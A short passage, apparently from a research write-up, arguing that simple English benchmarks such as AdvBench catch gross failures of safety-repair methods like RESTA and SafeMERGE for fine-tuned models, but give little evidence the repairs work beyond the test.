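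Simple benchmarks are also good at detecting gross failures. A plain test in English showed that RESTA had left the Yahoo-tuned Llama answering two-thirds of AdvBench's requests unsafely. Another plain test showed that replacing linear merging with TIES in SafeMERGE raised a maths-tuned Qwen-2's rate of harmful answers from 8.2 to 15.8 percent.

A simple benchmark can therefore provide strong evidence against a repair, but little evidence that the repair works in settings outside the test. A developer could use a list of plain English prompts to reject most candidate repairs, then run the full test only on the few that pass.
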